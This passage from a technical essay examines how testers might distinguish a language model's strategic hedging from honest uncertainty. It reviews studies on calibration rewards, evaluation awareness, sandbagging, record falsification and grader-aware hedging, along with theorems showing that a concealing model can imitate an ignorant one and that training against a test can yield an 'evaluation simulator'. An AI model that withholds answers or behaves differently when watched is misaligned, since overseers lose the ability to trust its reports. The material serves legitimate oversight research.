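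The control copy's type of training also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate worked solutions, one was trained by reinforcement learning, and one learned from the token probabilities a larger model assigned to the copy's own attempts. The original model's confidence before it wrote any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.594. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 0.320, so that copy tended to be more confident on problems it then failed. Learning from the larger model raised it to 0.644.

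When confidence was measured after reasoning, however, taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of solutions raised the reinforcement-learning copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered accuracy in the other two copies. The control should therefore use the same algorithm, prompts and number of steps as the consistency training, with only the reward changed. The developer should also measure confidence at the same point in every reply.

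The control copy can also learn to hedge from its training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on reward models, which score replies during training. In its control data, the preferred replies contained 37% more hedges than the rejected ones. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after it was trained on this data. A control copy trained on such data might hedge more for that reason alone, which would make the effect of consistency training look too small.

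### When more hedging means better calibration

Hedging can also rise because a model has learned to report its doubts accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for this called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A model that is 90% sure expects 0.81 if it says 90% and 0.65 if it says 50%, so hedging lowers its reward. Choosing a worse answer doesn't help either, because *p*² rises with *p*.

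The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested it on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
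| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the error on HotpotQA but increased it elsewhere. RLCR reduced it in both cases, though it needs labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewards combining accuracy and calibration pull training in conflicting directions. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward has the right optimum. This doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, but here the loss in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

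The base model was badly overconfident, so it had to express more doubt to become calibrated, even as it learned to answer more questions. Better calibration could also explain the 30-point rise in hedging in the invented example. To check, the developer can look at which questions the new hedges appear on. If they are mostly on questions where the model's answers vary when it is forced to guess, they look like better calibration. If they are just as common where 19 of 20 guesses agree, calibration is a weaker explanation, although the model may have learned that it often repeats errors on that topic.

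A developer with labels for some questions could also train a copy of the model with RLCR and include it in the comparison. In this hypothetical example, if that copy hedged on 45% of the questions at the same forced-guess confidence, better calibration could account for most of the rise from 20% to 55%.

### Choosing the starting checkpoint

A base model shows what hedging looks like before anyone has trained the model to be a cautious assistant, but its hedges depend on the kind of text it is continuing. It may give a bare name after a list of quiz questions and "not sure, but I think" after a forum post. The higher abstention that Ling and colleagues found in their smaller Gemma models after tuning could partly reflect the change from continuing text to answering as an assistant.

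A base model's probabilities also depend on the prompt, so its confidence is hard to compare with a tuned model's. Huang and colleagues counted 18 confident errors from the base version of Llama 3 8B. The tuned version made 637 with its usual chat format and 108 with a plain question-and-answer prompt, so removing the chat format eliminated 85% of the increase. Removing it eliminated about half of the increase for a Mistral model and two-thirds for a Qwen model. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for Llama or Qwen. The plain prompt also lacked the instruction and two example answers that the base models saw.

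The assistant checkpoint from just before consistency training is a better starting point than the base model, and every version should receive the same prompts. The choice of starting point can change the result. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned versions. A rise in hedging in a base model therefore wouldn't show that the same training makes a finished assistant hedge more.

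## Varying the chance of being checked

Comparing checkpoints requires access to a model's training history. With only the finished model, a tester can look for strategy more directly by keeping the question fixed and changing only whether someone seems likely to check the answer. Suppose the coding assistant answers "hard to say" when the prompt mentions a reviewer and "no records will be lost" when it doesn't. The assistant had the same facts both times, so missing information can't explain the difference.

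### Difficulty and exposure

The tester needs both easy and hard questions, and asks each one twice in separate conversations. One prompt ends with "A reviewer will compare your reply with a trial run" and the other with "No one will compare your reply with a trial run". The tester then fits

hedge = *β*₀ + *β*₁*D* + *β*₂*E* + *β*₃*DE* + error,

where "hedge" is 1 if the reply hedges and 0 if it doesn't, *D* is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, and *E* (exposure) is 1 if the prompt says a reviewer will check. The coefficient *β*₁ is the extra hedging on hard questions when no one checks. The effect of the check on easy questions is *β*₂, and *β*₃ is how much larger that effect is on hard questions.

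The table shows invented hedging rates for four kinds of model.

| Model | Easy, unchecked | Easy, checked | Hard, unchecked | Hard, checked | *β*₁ | *β*₂ | *β*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly uncertain | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges strategically | 5% | 35% | 60% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hedges out of habit | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluffs when unchecked | 5% | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 |

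Honest uncertainty should depend on difficulty alone. Habitual hedging should depend on neither difficulty nor checking, unless the hard questions or the notice contain wording that triggers the habit. Strategic hedging should change with checking, so *β*₂ should be positive if reviewers mark down errors and negative if they mark down needless vagueness.

The interaction, *β*₃, is harder to interpret. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, a reviewer checks with probability *e*, an error that the reviewer catches loses *L* points and a hedge always loses *c* points. The model does better by hedging when

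*e*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

At *L* = 10 and *c* = 1, a model that is 60% sure should hedge once the chance of a check exceeds 25%. A model that is 95% sure should never hedge, because even a check that is guaranteed to happen lowers its expected score by only half a point, which is less than *c*. Checking would therefore make a blame-avoiding model hedge more mainly on hard questions, so *β*₃ would be positive.

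But on those questions the hedge may be accurate, and the plain answer the model gives when no one checks may be misleading. The bluffing model in the table behaves this way. A positive *β*₃ shows that the model responds to checking, but not that its hedges conceal usable answers. *β*₂ is better evidence of concealment, because the model has an answer to easy questions. In this example, hedging at 95% confidence is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than 20 times the penalty for a hedge, which is possible if graders penalize vagueness very little.

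The size of *β*₃ also depends on whether hedging is measured in percentages or log-odds. Doubling the odds of a hedge raises a 5% rate to 9.5% but a 50% rate to 67%. A check that had the same effect on the odds everywhere would therefore produce a positive *β*₃ when rates are measured in percentages. A logistic regression avoids this because it works with log-odds.

### Estimating difficulty without labels

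The tester can measure difficulty by making the model guess the answer to each question 20 times, in conversations that don't mention checking. A question counts as easy if all 20 guesses agree and hard if they scatter. It counts as easy even if the repeated answer is false, since the model could still withhold that answer. Token probabilities, which predicted abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, take less compute to measure because they need only one run per question.

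Mistakes in sorting the questions can't create an overall effect of checking, because every question appears in both conditions, but they can make the effect appear in the wrong group. If a fifth of the "easy" questions are actually hard for the bluffing model, its 40-point rise on hard questions will appear as an 8-point rise on "easy" ones, and the tester may mistake this for strategic hedging. Leaving out questions of medium difficulty reduces this risk.

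### Watched and unwatched prompts

None of the experiments closest to this design crossed difficulty with checking, and most didn't count hedges. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) did count them in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, where they gave GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and date problems under two prompts. In the watched prompt, they told the model that someone would review its reasoning and asked it to show its steps. In the unwatched one, they asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. They ran each combination of prompt and reasoning level 24 times.

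Hedging was rare. It appeared in two of the 24 watched runs at high reasoning (8.3%) and one of the 24 unwatched runs at medium reasoning (4.2%). A sample of 24 per cell is roughly enough to detect a rise from 5% to 35%, but not a much smaller one. The model could also usually solve the problems, so there may have been little doubt to express.

The prompts also asked for different formats, and format alone can change how much a model hedges. A reply that is only a number can't include "probably", whereas the watched replies contained over 1,000 more characters of reasoning. Ahmed and colleagues detected hedges by searching for words such as "might" and "unsure", which are more likely to appear in a longer reply. Even a clear difference in hedging would therefore have been hard to attribute to being watched.

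The same model's hedging changed somewhat more when the prompt praised a style of answering. It hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of runs when the prompt praised caution, and in 4.2% when the prompt praised confident, concise answers. Wrong answers without a hedge fell from eight to four. Across both reasoning levels, the model hedged in about seven of 48 runs with the cautious prompt and two of 48 with the confident one, a difference that could still be due to chance. The cautious prompt also rewarded the model for hedging when uncertain, so a model that was only following instructions would behave the same way.

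Permission to hedge had the clearest effect. When Ahmed and colleagues asked a model for up to three references and allowed it to say it was uncertain instead, the model gave no references and expressed uncertainty in nearly 75% of replies. A tester should therefore give the same permission to hedge in the checked and unchecked prompts.

### Notices that mention an evaluation or a check

In a much larger experiment, *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models falsified records, used a risky tool that the prompt warned against, or underperformed on questions about hazardous knowledge. The experiment had 39,165 planned runs of seven open-weight models. In all three tasks, some prompts included a sentence saying that the task was part of an evaluation.

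That sentence shifted all three behaviours, but weakly. When models filled in records using software tools, the average rate of falsification fell from 32.4% to 25.4%. The rate fell in 12 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, but it fell in all three repetitions in only one of them. Use of the risky tool fell in 13 of 21 combinations when the safe tool had failed permanently. When the safe tool was only temporarily unavailable, use of the risky tool rose in as many combinations as it fell.

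Underperformance is the closest of the three to hedging, because a model that underperforms withholds answers it has. Qi and colleagues measured it as the change in accuracy on hazardous questions minus the change on harmless ones. This has the same form as *β*₃, with hazard in place of difficulty. Mentioning the evaluation lowered the measure in six of the seven models, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The measure fell by 17.3 to 36.2 points when models were explicitly told to answer wrongly if a correct answer could help someone cause harm.

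Telling models that someone might check the record is closer to the manipulation needed to test for hedging, and it had no consistent effect. Falsification rose in five combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in 23. However, models in that part of the experiment falsified only 3.5% of records when the prompt didn't mention an evaluation, so there was little falsification for a check to deter. The researchers also varied how prominently the software tools mentioned verification, in settings where falsification was more common. In the largest of these comparisons, falsification rose in ten combinations and fell in 13.

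Those counts are hard to tell from noise. In another comparison, the models happened to receive identical text in both conditions for two of the scenarios, and seven combinations still rose while five fell. Tests for hedging should include a comparison like this, with the same notice in both groups, to measure how large a difference chance produces.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, varied the monitoring more carefully but measured only style. They ran 100 debates, 20 in each of five conditions, in which four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. They mainly measured the ratio of different words to total words, and how much it rose between the first round and the last.

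| What the prompt said | Average rise in word variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating | 24.9% |
| Monitoring and evaluation, with no institution named | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating | 22.2% |
| No one is monitoring | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring | 17.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differed significantly from each other. This is weak evidence that monitoring itself changed the model's vocabulary, and weak support for the paper's suggestion that models respond more to human monitors than to automated ones. The model wrote slightly longer messages when the prompt described an audience, so a prompt that mentions readers isn't neutral, even without monitoring.

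The unmonitored prompt used the same words as the monitored one ("observed", "recorded", "evaluated") but negated them. If those words alone triggered a cautious style, both prompts should produce it. Matched prompts like these are worth copying because they reduce the risk of mistaking a reaction to the words for a response to being checked.

### Hedging for a suspected grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides better evidence that a model hedges for a checker's benefit. It describes Anthropic's investigation of a model in training that appeared to expect a grader. The researchers converted the model's activations from coding tasks into short descriptions in words. In tasks where a model could easily exploit an automated grader, the descriptions often referred to being graded, although the model's text almost never did. These references became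 more common at later checkpoints.

The researchers then used activation steering to weaken the model's representation of a grader. They found the steering direction by contrasting "The Assistant is writing code:" with versions that added, for example, that the assistant was in training and would be graded. The steered model hedged less often by flagging minor decisions as judgment calls. It also remarked less on its own good conduct and declared less often that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour fell too, which suggests that graders had been rewarding these habits.

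This hedging fits the definition of strategic hedging fairly well, because it earns reward and becomes rarer when the model's representation of a grader weakens. But there is no measure of the model's confidence in the decisions it hedged about. Some of them may really have been judgment calls, and the reduced hedging might have left users less informed. The steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, rather than its solutions.

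Habit may explain part of the result. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same behaviours became less common, but signs of grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the training prompts was therefore also causing the hedges. Anthropic ran these experiments on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one it released, and found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model.

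### When a notice calls for more care

A notice of checking can also change how an honest model should reply. A review may suggest that mistakes would be serious, which justifies a higher threshold for answering. The model may also think harder and notice a real problem. The tester can limit the first effect by saying that replies are chosen for review at random and that the engineer will use every reply in the same way. The tester can detect the second effect by requiring a guess under both notices, because the guesses would change or spread over more answers.

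Another approach is to use two notices that differ only in what reviewers penalize. One says that reviewers mark down wrong answers, and the other says that they mark down vague replies to questions the assistant could have answered. If the notices act only as a general call for care, both should have a similar effect on hedging. A strategic model should hedge more under the notice about errors and less under the notice about vagueness. But an obedient model might do the same if it treats the notices as instructions about how to write.

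If the tester changes only the stated chance of a check, the model has less that it could read as an instruction. "Reviewers check 1 reply in 100" and "Reviewers check 99 replies in 100" have almost the same wording, so a habit triggered by the word "reviewers" should appear equally under both, while a model that weighs the risk should respond to the number. As with stated thresholds, the tester should first confirm that the model can use such a number, for example in a simple game.

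### Models that already suspect a test

The model also has to believe the notice. "No one will check this reply" is an odd thing for an engineer to write, and may itself make the model suspect an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did. A tester therefore can't make the model certain that it is unchecked, but may be able to make it think a check is less likely.

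Suppose the strategic model in the table hedges on 5% of easy questions when it is certain that no one will check and 35% when it is certain that someone will, rising linearly in between. If it puts the chance of a check at 70% after a notice that no one will check and 95% after a notice that someone will, its hedging rises only from 26% to 33.5%. If conversations are independent, a tester needs about 24 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the full 30-point difference, but about 580 for the 7.5-point difference. So a small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence of honesty. A clear effect on easy questions is still informative, because the model's doubts about the notices make an effect harder to detect.

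A model's suspicion that it is being tested is difficult to measure and correct for. Anthropic tried probes, descriptions of activations and follow-up questions on Claude Mythos 5. All three methods showed high rates of evaluation awareness in its simulated audits, but the sets of conversations they flagged overlapped only weakly. Scenarios built from real coding sessions produced the least awareness, though still more than actual use did. A tester could put both notices in scenarios like these, or where they would appear in real software projects, such as in a review policy.

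A tester with access to activations could also steer against the model's representation of being tested and ask the easy questions again. If hedging falls while the forced guesses stay the same, the expectation of a test probably contributed to the hedging. The tester should also try steering in an unrelated direction, since almost any disturbance to the activations might change how a model words its replies.

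## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A tester who varies payoffs, evidence or the chance of a check still sees only the model's outputs. These can show that a model has an answer, if the model reveals it, but they can't prove that it has none. The problem is one of identifiability. A property is identifiable from a set of tests if models that differ in that property always differ in the probability of some output. If two models differ in the property but give every output with the same probability, no result from those tests can distinguish them.

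### An ignorant twin

Suppose the coding assistant knows that the database change is safe but always behaves as if it didn't. It says "hard to say", guesses "safe" half the time when forced to choose, bets as if it were 50% sure, and doesn't change its answers when told about reviewers. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that it gives reply *y* to prompt *x*.

Now imagine a second model with no information about whether the change is safe. For each prompt in the tests, it picks its reply using the same probabilities *P*(*y* | *x*). A large enough lookup table could do this. The table wouldn't contain the answer, because none of the first model's replies favours "safe" over "unsafe". For any series of *n* replies,

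Pr(replies | knows) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*yₙ* | *xₙ*) = Pr(replies | doesn't know).

The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the replies do not change the odds between the two models. A thousand more samples from the same tests would not change them either.

Testing is still useful up to that point, because few strategic hedgers may be this thorough. If a tenth of them would pass every test, compared with half of honestly uncertain models, then passing multiplies the odds of honesty over strategy by five. More samples of the same kind would not change those odds further. The construction also fails if the first model's forced guesses favour "safe", because any model that matched them would also favour "safe".

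### Two theorems

The twin argument covers a model that hedges throughout. A related problem arises when a model behaves differently during tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this problem for claims about a model's underlying goals. Its theorem assumes that the evaluator sees a finite set of interactions, that the model can respond to signs that it is being evaluated, and that two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour in those interactions but different behaviour elsewhere. No test limited to those interactions can then show which hypothesis is true.

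The conclusion is almost a restatement of the third assumption, so its relevance depends largely on whether real models satisfy that assumption. Santos-Grueiro doesn't estimate how often they do, but gives two examples to show that it is possible. In the first, two simulated agents had to avoid lava on the way to a goal. One avoided it, and the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. In tests where guardrails were always present, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

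In the second example, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B to print one label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and another when it indicated deployment. The model did this perfectly on new questions. Rewording the system prompts cut the share of replies with the right label to 15.9%, and two-thirds had no valid label. But no reworded evaluation prompt produced the deployment label. Rewording a test can therefore disrupt a conditional behaviour without revealing what the model does outside the test.

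The paper also limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*),

where *V* is the largest possible difference in the probability of any type of reply, and *I* is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested. If the model's observations let it guess correctly 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and *V* is at most 0.1. Its hedging rate could then differ by no more than 10 percentage points. Realistic tests therefore help against a model that hedges only when it suspects a test, or only when it doesn't. They don't help against the assistant with the ignorant twin, which hedges equally in both settings.

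*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) compares models by which inputs they can tell apart. One model is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. The theory assumes that a model's reply depends only on the distinctions it draws, with no memory between questions. A sharper model can then copy a less sharp one exactly, and no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell the two apart, however sharp the evaluator is. A less sharp model can't copy a sharper one in the same way. If it can't separate two inputs, it has to treat them alike, so it gets at least one wrong when they need different answers.

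Mahran concludes that testing can refute a false claim of ability but not a false claim of ignorance. For example, an assistant might be shown two scripts, one that deletes customers' orders and one that keeps them. If it falsely claims to see the difference, it will fail when the tester asks about both. But if it sees the difference and claims not to, it can answer "hard to say" both times, just as an assistant that really couldn't tell would.

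Mahran also describes a detector that treats failure on the evaluator's tests as a sign of concealment. A model that hides only the abilities beyond the evaluator's own level can pass all of those tests, while an honestly weaker model fails some of them, so the detector flags the honest model and misses the concealing one. Anyone validating a test for strategic hedging therefore needs a comparison group of honestly uncertain models that hedge about as often as the strategic ones.

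These results show that exact imitation is possible, but not that a model would attempt it or could work out how. To pass as a weaker model, it has to know what mistakes that model makes. The theory also covers only whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for answering a question but not sufficient. By Mahran's definition, a model that can copy out its prompts can already tell them apart. Most of a language model's honest hedges would therefore come from failing to work out the answer, which the theory doesn't cover.

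### What can break the tie

The twin matches the assistant's replies on a particular set of tests, so a tester needs evidence of another kind or from other situations.

Activations may help distinguish honest uncertainty from strategic hedging, because models with identical outputs can differ internally. The Probe of Internal Recognition, for example, found answers that models had concealed. Mahran points out that this evidence is again one-sided. A probe that separates two cases shows that the model represents them differently, but a probe that finds no difference may have discarded the relevant information.

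A record that the model can't alter can also help. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that the model can't influence those sources and the tester checks all the sources against each other. If a server log shows that the assistant compared the record counts before replying "hard to say", its reply doesn't fit the log. Asking the assistant to explain its hedge is less useful, because the assistant also controls the explanation.

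Training history can make it less plausible that a model lacks the answer. If an earlier checkpoint answered the question correctly every time, the current model can probably still produce the answer, although later training could have erased it. A tester with access to the weights can also change them and measure the effect on performance. Mahran describes experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Models performing at full ability got worse as the noise increased, but among models told to underperform, accuracy rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran suggests that the instruction's effect depends on a small part of the input or weights, which noise disrupts before it disrupts the underlying ability.

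The same method might work on hedges. If noise makes the assistant stop hedging and answer correctly, the assistant probably knew the answer. But noise could disrupt a habit as easily as a strategy, so the tester would still need to vary the incentive to hedge.

A tester with access only to outputs has to try the assistant in new situations. In some of them, the assistant may not recognise that its response reveals what it knows, or that an incentive has changed. For example, it might hedge when asked for the date of a backup but enter that date in a maintenance form. If it conceals the date there too, the twin argument still applies, because an assistant that does not know the date could produce the same outputs across the larger set of tests.

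The tester can also increase what the assistant loses by feigning ignorance, as larger prizes do in the betting test. If the assistant still guesses at random when doing so loses it more than it gains from being vague, its behaviour matches the twin's, but the gain from vagueness no longer explains that behaviour.

### Why verified examples are scarce

To test how well any of these methods works, a tester needs hedges already known to be strategic and others known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for deception in general. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

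Strategy can be hard to tell from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is more like the opossum. Similarly, if researchers train a model to say "hard to say" whenever a prompt mentions a reviewer, they may have created a habit triggered by the word "reviewer". A detector that works on this model may detect only that habit, and not strategic hedging.

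Models may also be playing a role. One widely used test gives a model the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but also described its posture and facial expression as if writing a story. When asked who would most likely write such prompts, it often suggested an AI researcher. It isn't clear that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

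Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim wasn't a lie. The false warning in Kumaran's abstention prompt may likewise have given models an honest reason to hedge.

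Two workarounds help only partly. If a model's written reasoning states an intention to mislead, the label is usually clear. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise the stated intention, and could fail on models that don't write it down. Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then have it conceal that belief, but they still have to check that the belief took hold, and concealment makes this harder.

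### Whether there is a belief to find

A language model may not have a single belief for a detector to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a model's apparent beliefs change with context much more than a person's do. If we know what an agent wants, we can often infer what it believes from what it does, but we may know neither a language model's goals nor its beliefs. A model might answer "Hard to say" because it is unsure and wants to be accurate, or because it is sure and wants to avoid blame.

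Even for people, the content of a belief can be indeterminate. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. Similarly, a model may have some disposition to treat a database change as safe but no definite probability to withhold.

One reply is to adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, as Smith and colleagues do, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Smolin and Wilder's one-number model of belief is a simple application of this view. On this view, if the assistant and its twin would behave identically in every possible situation, they have the same beliefs, and there is no hidden answer for the tests to miss.

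This reply works best against the most extreme version of the twin argument, because an answer that a model would never use under any circumstances is hardly usable. The practical problem remains, because a tester sees only some situations and the two models could differ in others. Several combinations of beliefs and goals can also predict the same behaviour. Tests therefore need to cover the situations where a withheld answer would matter, such as those in which the assistant acts on its own.

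Defining belief this way also limits what probes can show. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only a table of stored replies. Some of those replies might look deceptive, but the table would have no internal pattern that a probe could use to identify them. Real models aren't lookup tables, but a belief that predicts their behaviour need not correspond to any one direction in their activations.

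### When most flags are wrong

As the probe example showed, most flags can be false alarms when few hedges conceal an answer, and strategic hedges may be rarer still. Let *π* be the share of hedges that are strategic, *s* the share of those that a test flags, and *f* the share of other hedges that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

*sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

If 2% of 10,000 hedges are strategic, a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 160 of the 200 strategic hedges and 490 of the 9,800 others. Only 160 of its 650 flags, or about 25%, would be correct.

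Requiring two tests to agree helps if their errors are independent. With the same error rates, both tests flag 128 of the strategic hedges and about 25 of the others, so 84% of the joint flags are right. But requiring agreement also raises the number of missed strategic hedges from 40 to 72. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, agreement adds nothing. The last column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

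| Strategic share of hedges | Flags right, one test | Two independent tests | Two tests sharing half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 56% | 11% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% | 34% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 74% |

Shared errors are likely here because several tests measure the same thing. Forced guesses and activation probes both detect a withheld answer, even when the model is hedging only out of habit. Suppose 2% of hedges are strategic and another 20% are habitual hedges on questions the model can answer. Even if both tests detect withheld answers perfectly, only 2 of every 22 hedges they both flag, about 9%, will be strategic. A test that changes the model's incentives adds more than a third test for a withheld answer. Mahran proves that, in general, another monitor helps only if it separates cases that the existing ones can't.

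The share of hedges that are strategic is also hard to estimate. With the error rates above, a test should flag 6.5% of hedges if 2% are strategic. But a test with a 6.5% false-alarm rate would flag the same percentage if none were strategic. To tell these two cases apart, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate precisely, which requires a large set of hedges known not to be strategic.

### Judges looking for vagueness

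Few studies have measured how well anyone can spot deliberate vagueness. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models could detect ten kinds of manipulation, including deliberate vagueness. They set up small models to answer evasively on one topic, such as AI or exercise, and normally on others. The models acting as judges saw one question and one reply at a time. Some were told to look for vagueness, some were given definitions of all ten kinds, and some were given only a general description of manipulation. The table shows the share of vague replies that each judge missed.

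| Judge | Told to look for vagueness | Given all ten definitions | Given a general description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 41% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 97% | over 99% |
| o3 | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | not tested | 12% |

The newer GPT model did worse than the older one in all three conditions. Claude Opus 4 missed few vague replies even with the general description, but it flagged 29% of the normal ones. If 2% of replies were deliberately vague, about 6% of its flags would be right. GPT-4.1 did much better when told what to look for. It flagged 0.5% of normal replies, so about 76% of its flags would be right at the same 2% rate.

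That 76% is too optimistic for hedging, because the judges had to tell vague replies from ordinary, direct answers, which is easier than telling a strategic hedge from an honest one. The vague models were also following instructions, so their replies didn't depend on a payoff as strategic hedges would. Human annotators also had trouble agreeing on vagueness. Their agreement score was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the majority matched the intended label in all 40 examples they checked. The study shows that a single reply reveals little, but it didn't compare a model's replies across different conditions.

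### When a test becomes a training target

A developer who finds a good test may want to train the model to pass it. Suppose the developer penalises hedges on questions where the model's forced guesses agree and accepts them where the guesses scatter. The model could earn full reward by answering the questions it knows, which would make it more honest, or by continuing to hedge and learning to scatter its guesses, which would not.

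Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this problem. They compare an honest model, which gives the answer it considers most probable, with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, any model that always earns the highest possible reward is a simulator. Even if feedback during training is perfect, training based only on behaviour may still produce a simulator when the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations, because both kinds of model earn the same reward during training.

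The second result shows what training may produce, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may tend to produce honest models, for example because honesty is easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues also require a definite answer to every question, so a model in their theory can't hedge. But the same problem arises with hedging, because a reward based on a test can't distinguish a model that has stopped hedging strategically from one that has learned to make its strategic hedges look honest.

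The flag rate from the earlier example can't show whether training removed strategic hedges or disguised them either. Before training, the test flags 650 of 10,000 hedges. If training removes the 200 strategic hedges, the test flags 490 of the remaining 9,800, which is 5%. If training instead makes those 200 look like honest hedges, the test flags 500 of 10,000, which is also 5%. No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a hedging test to see which happens. A developer can keep some tests out of training for measurement, but a model that has learned to scatter its guesses may pass those too if they also rely on forced guesses.
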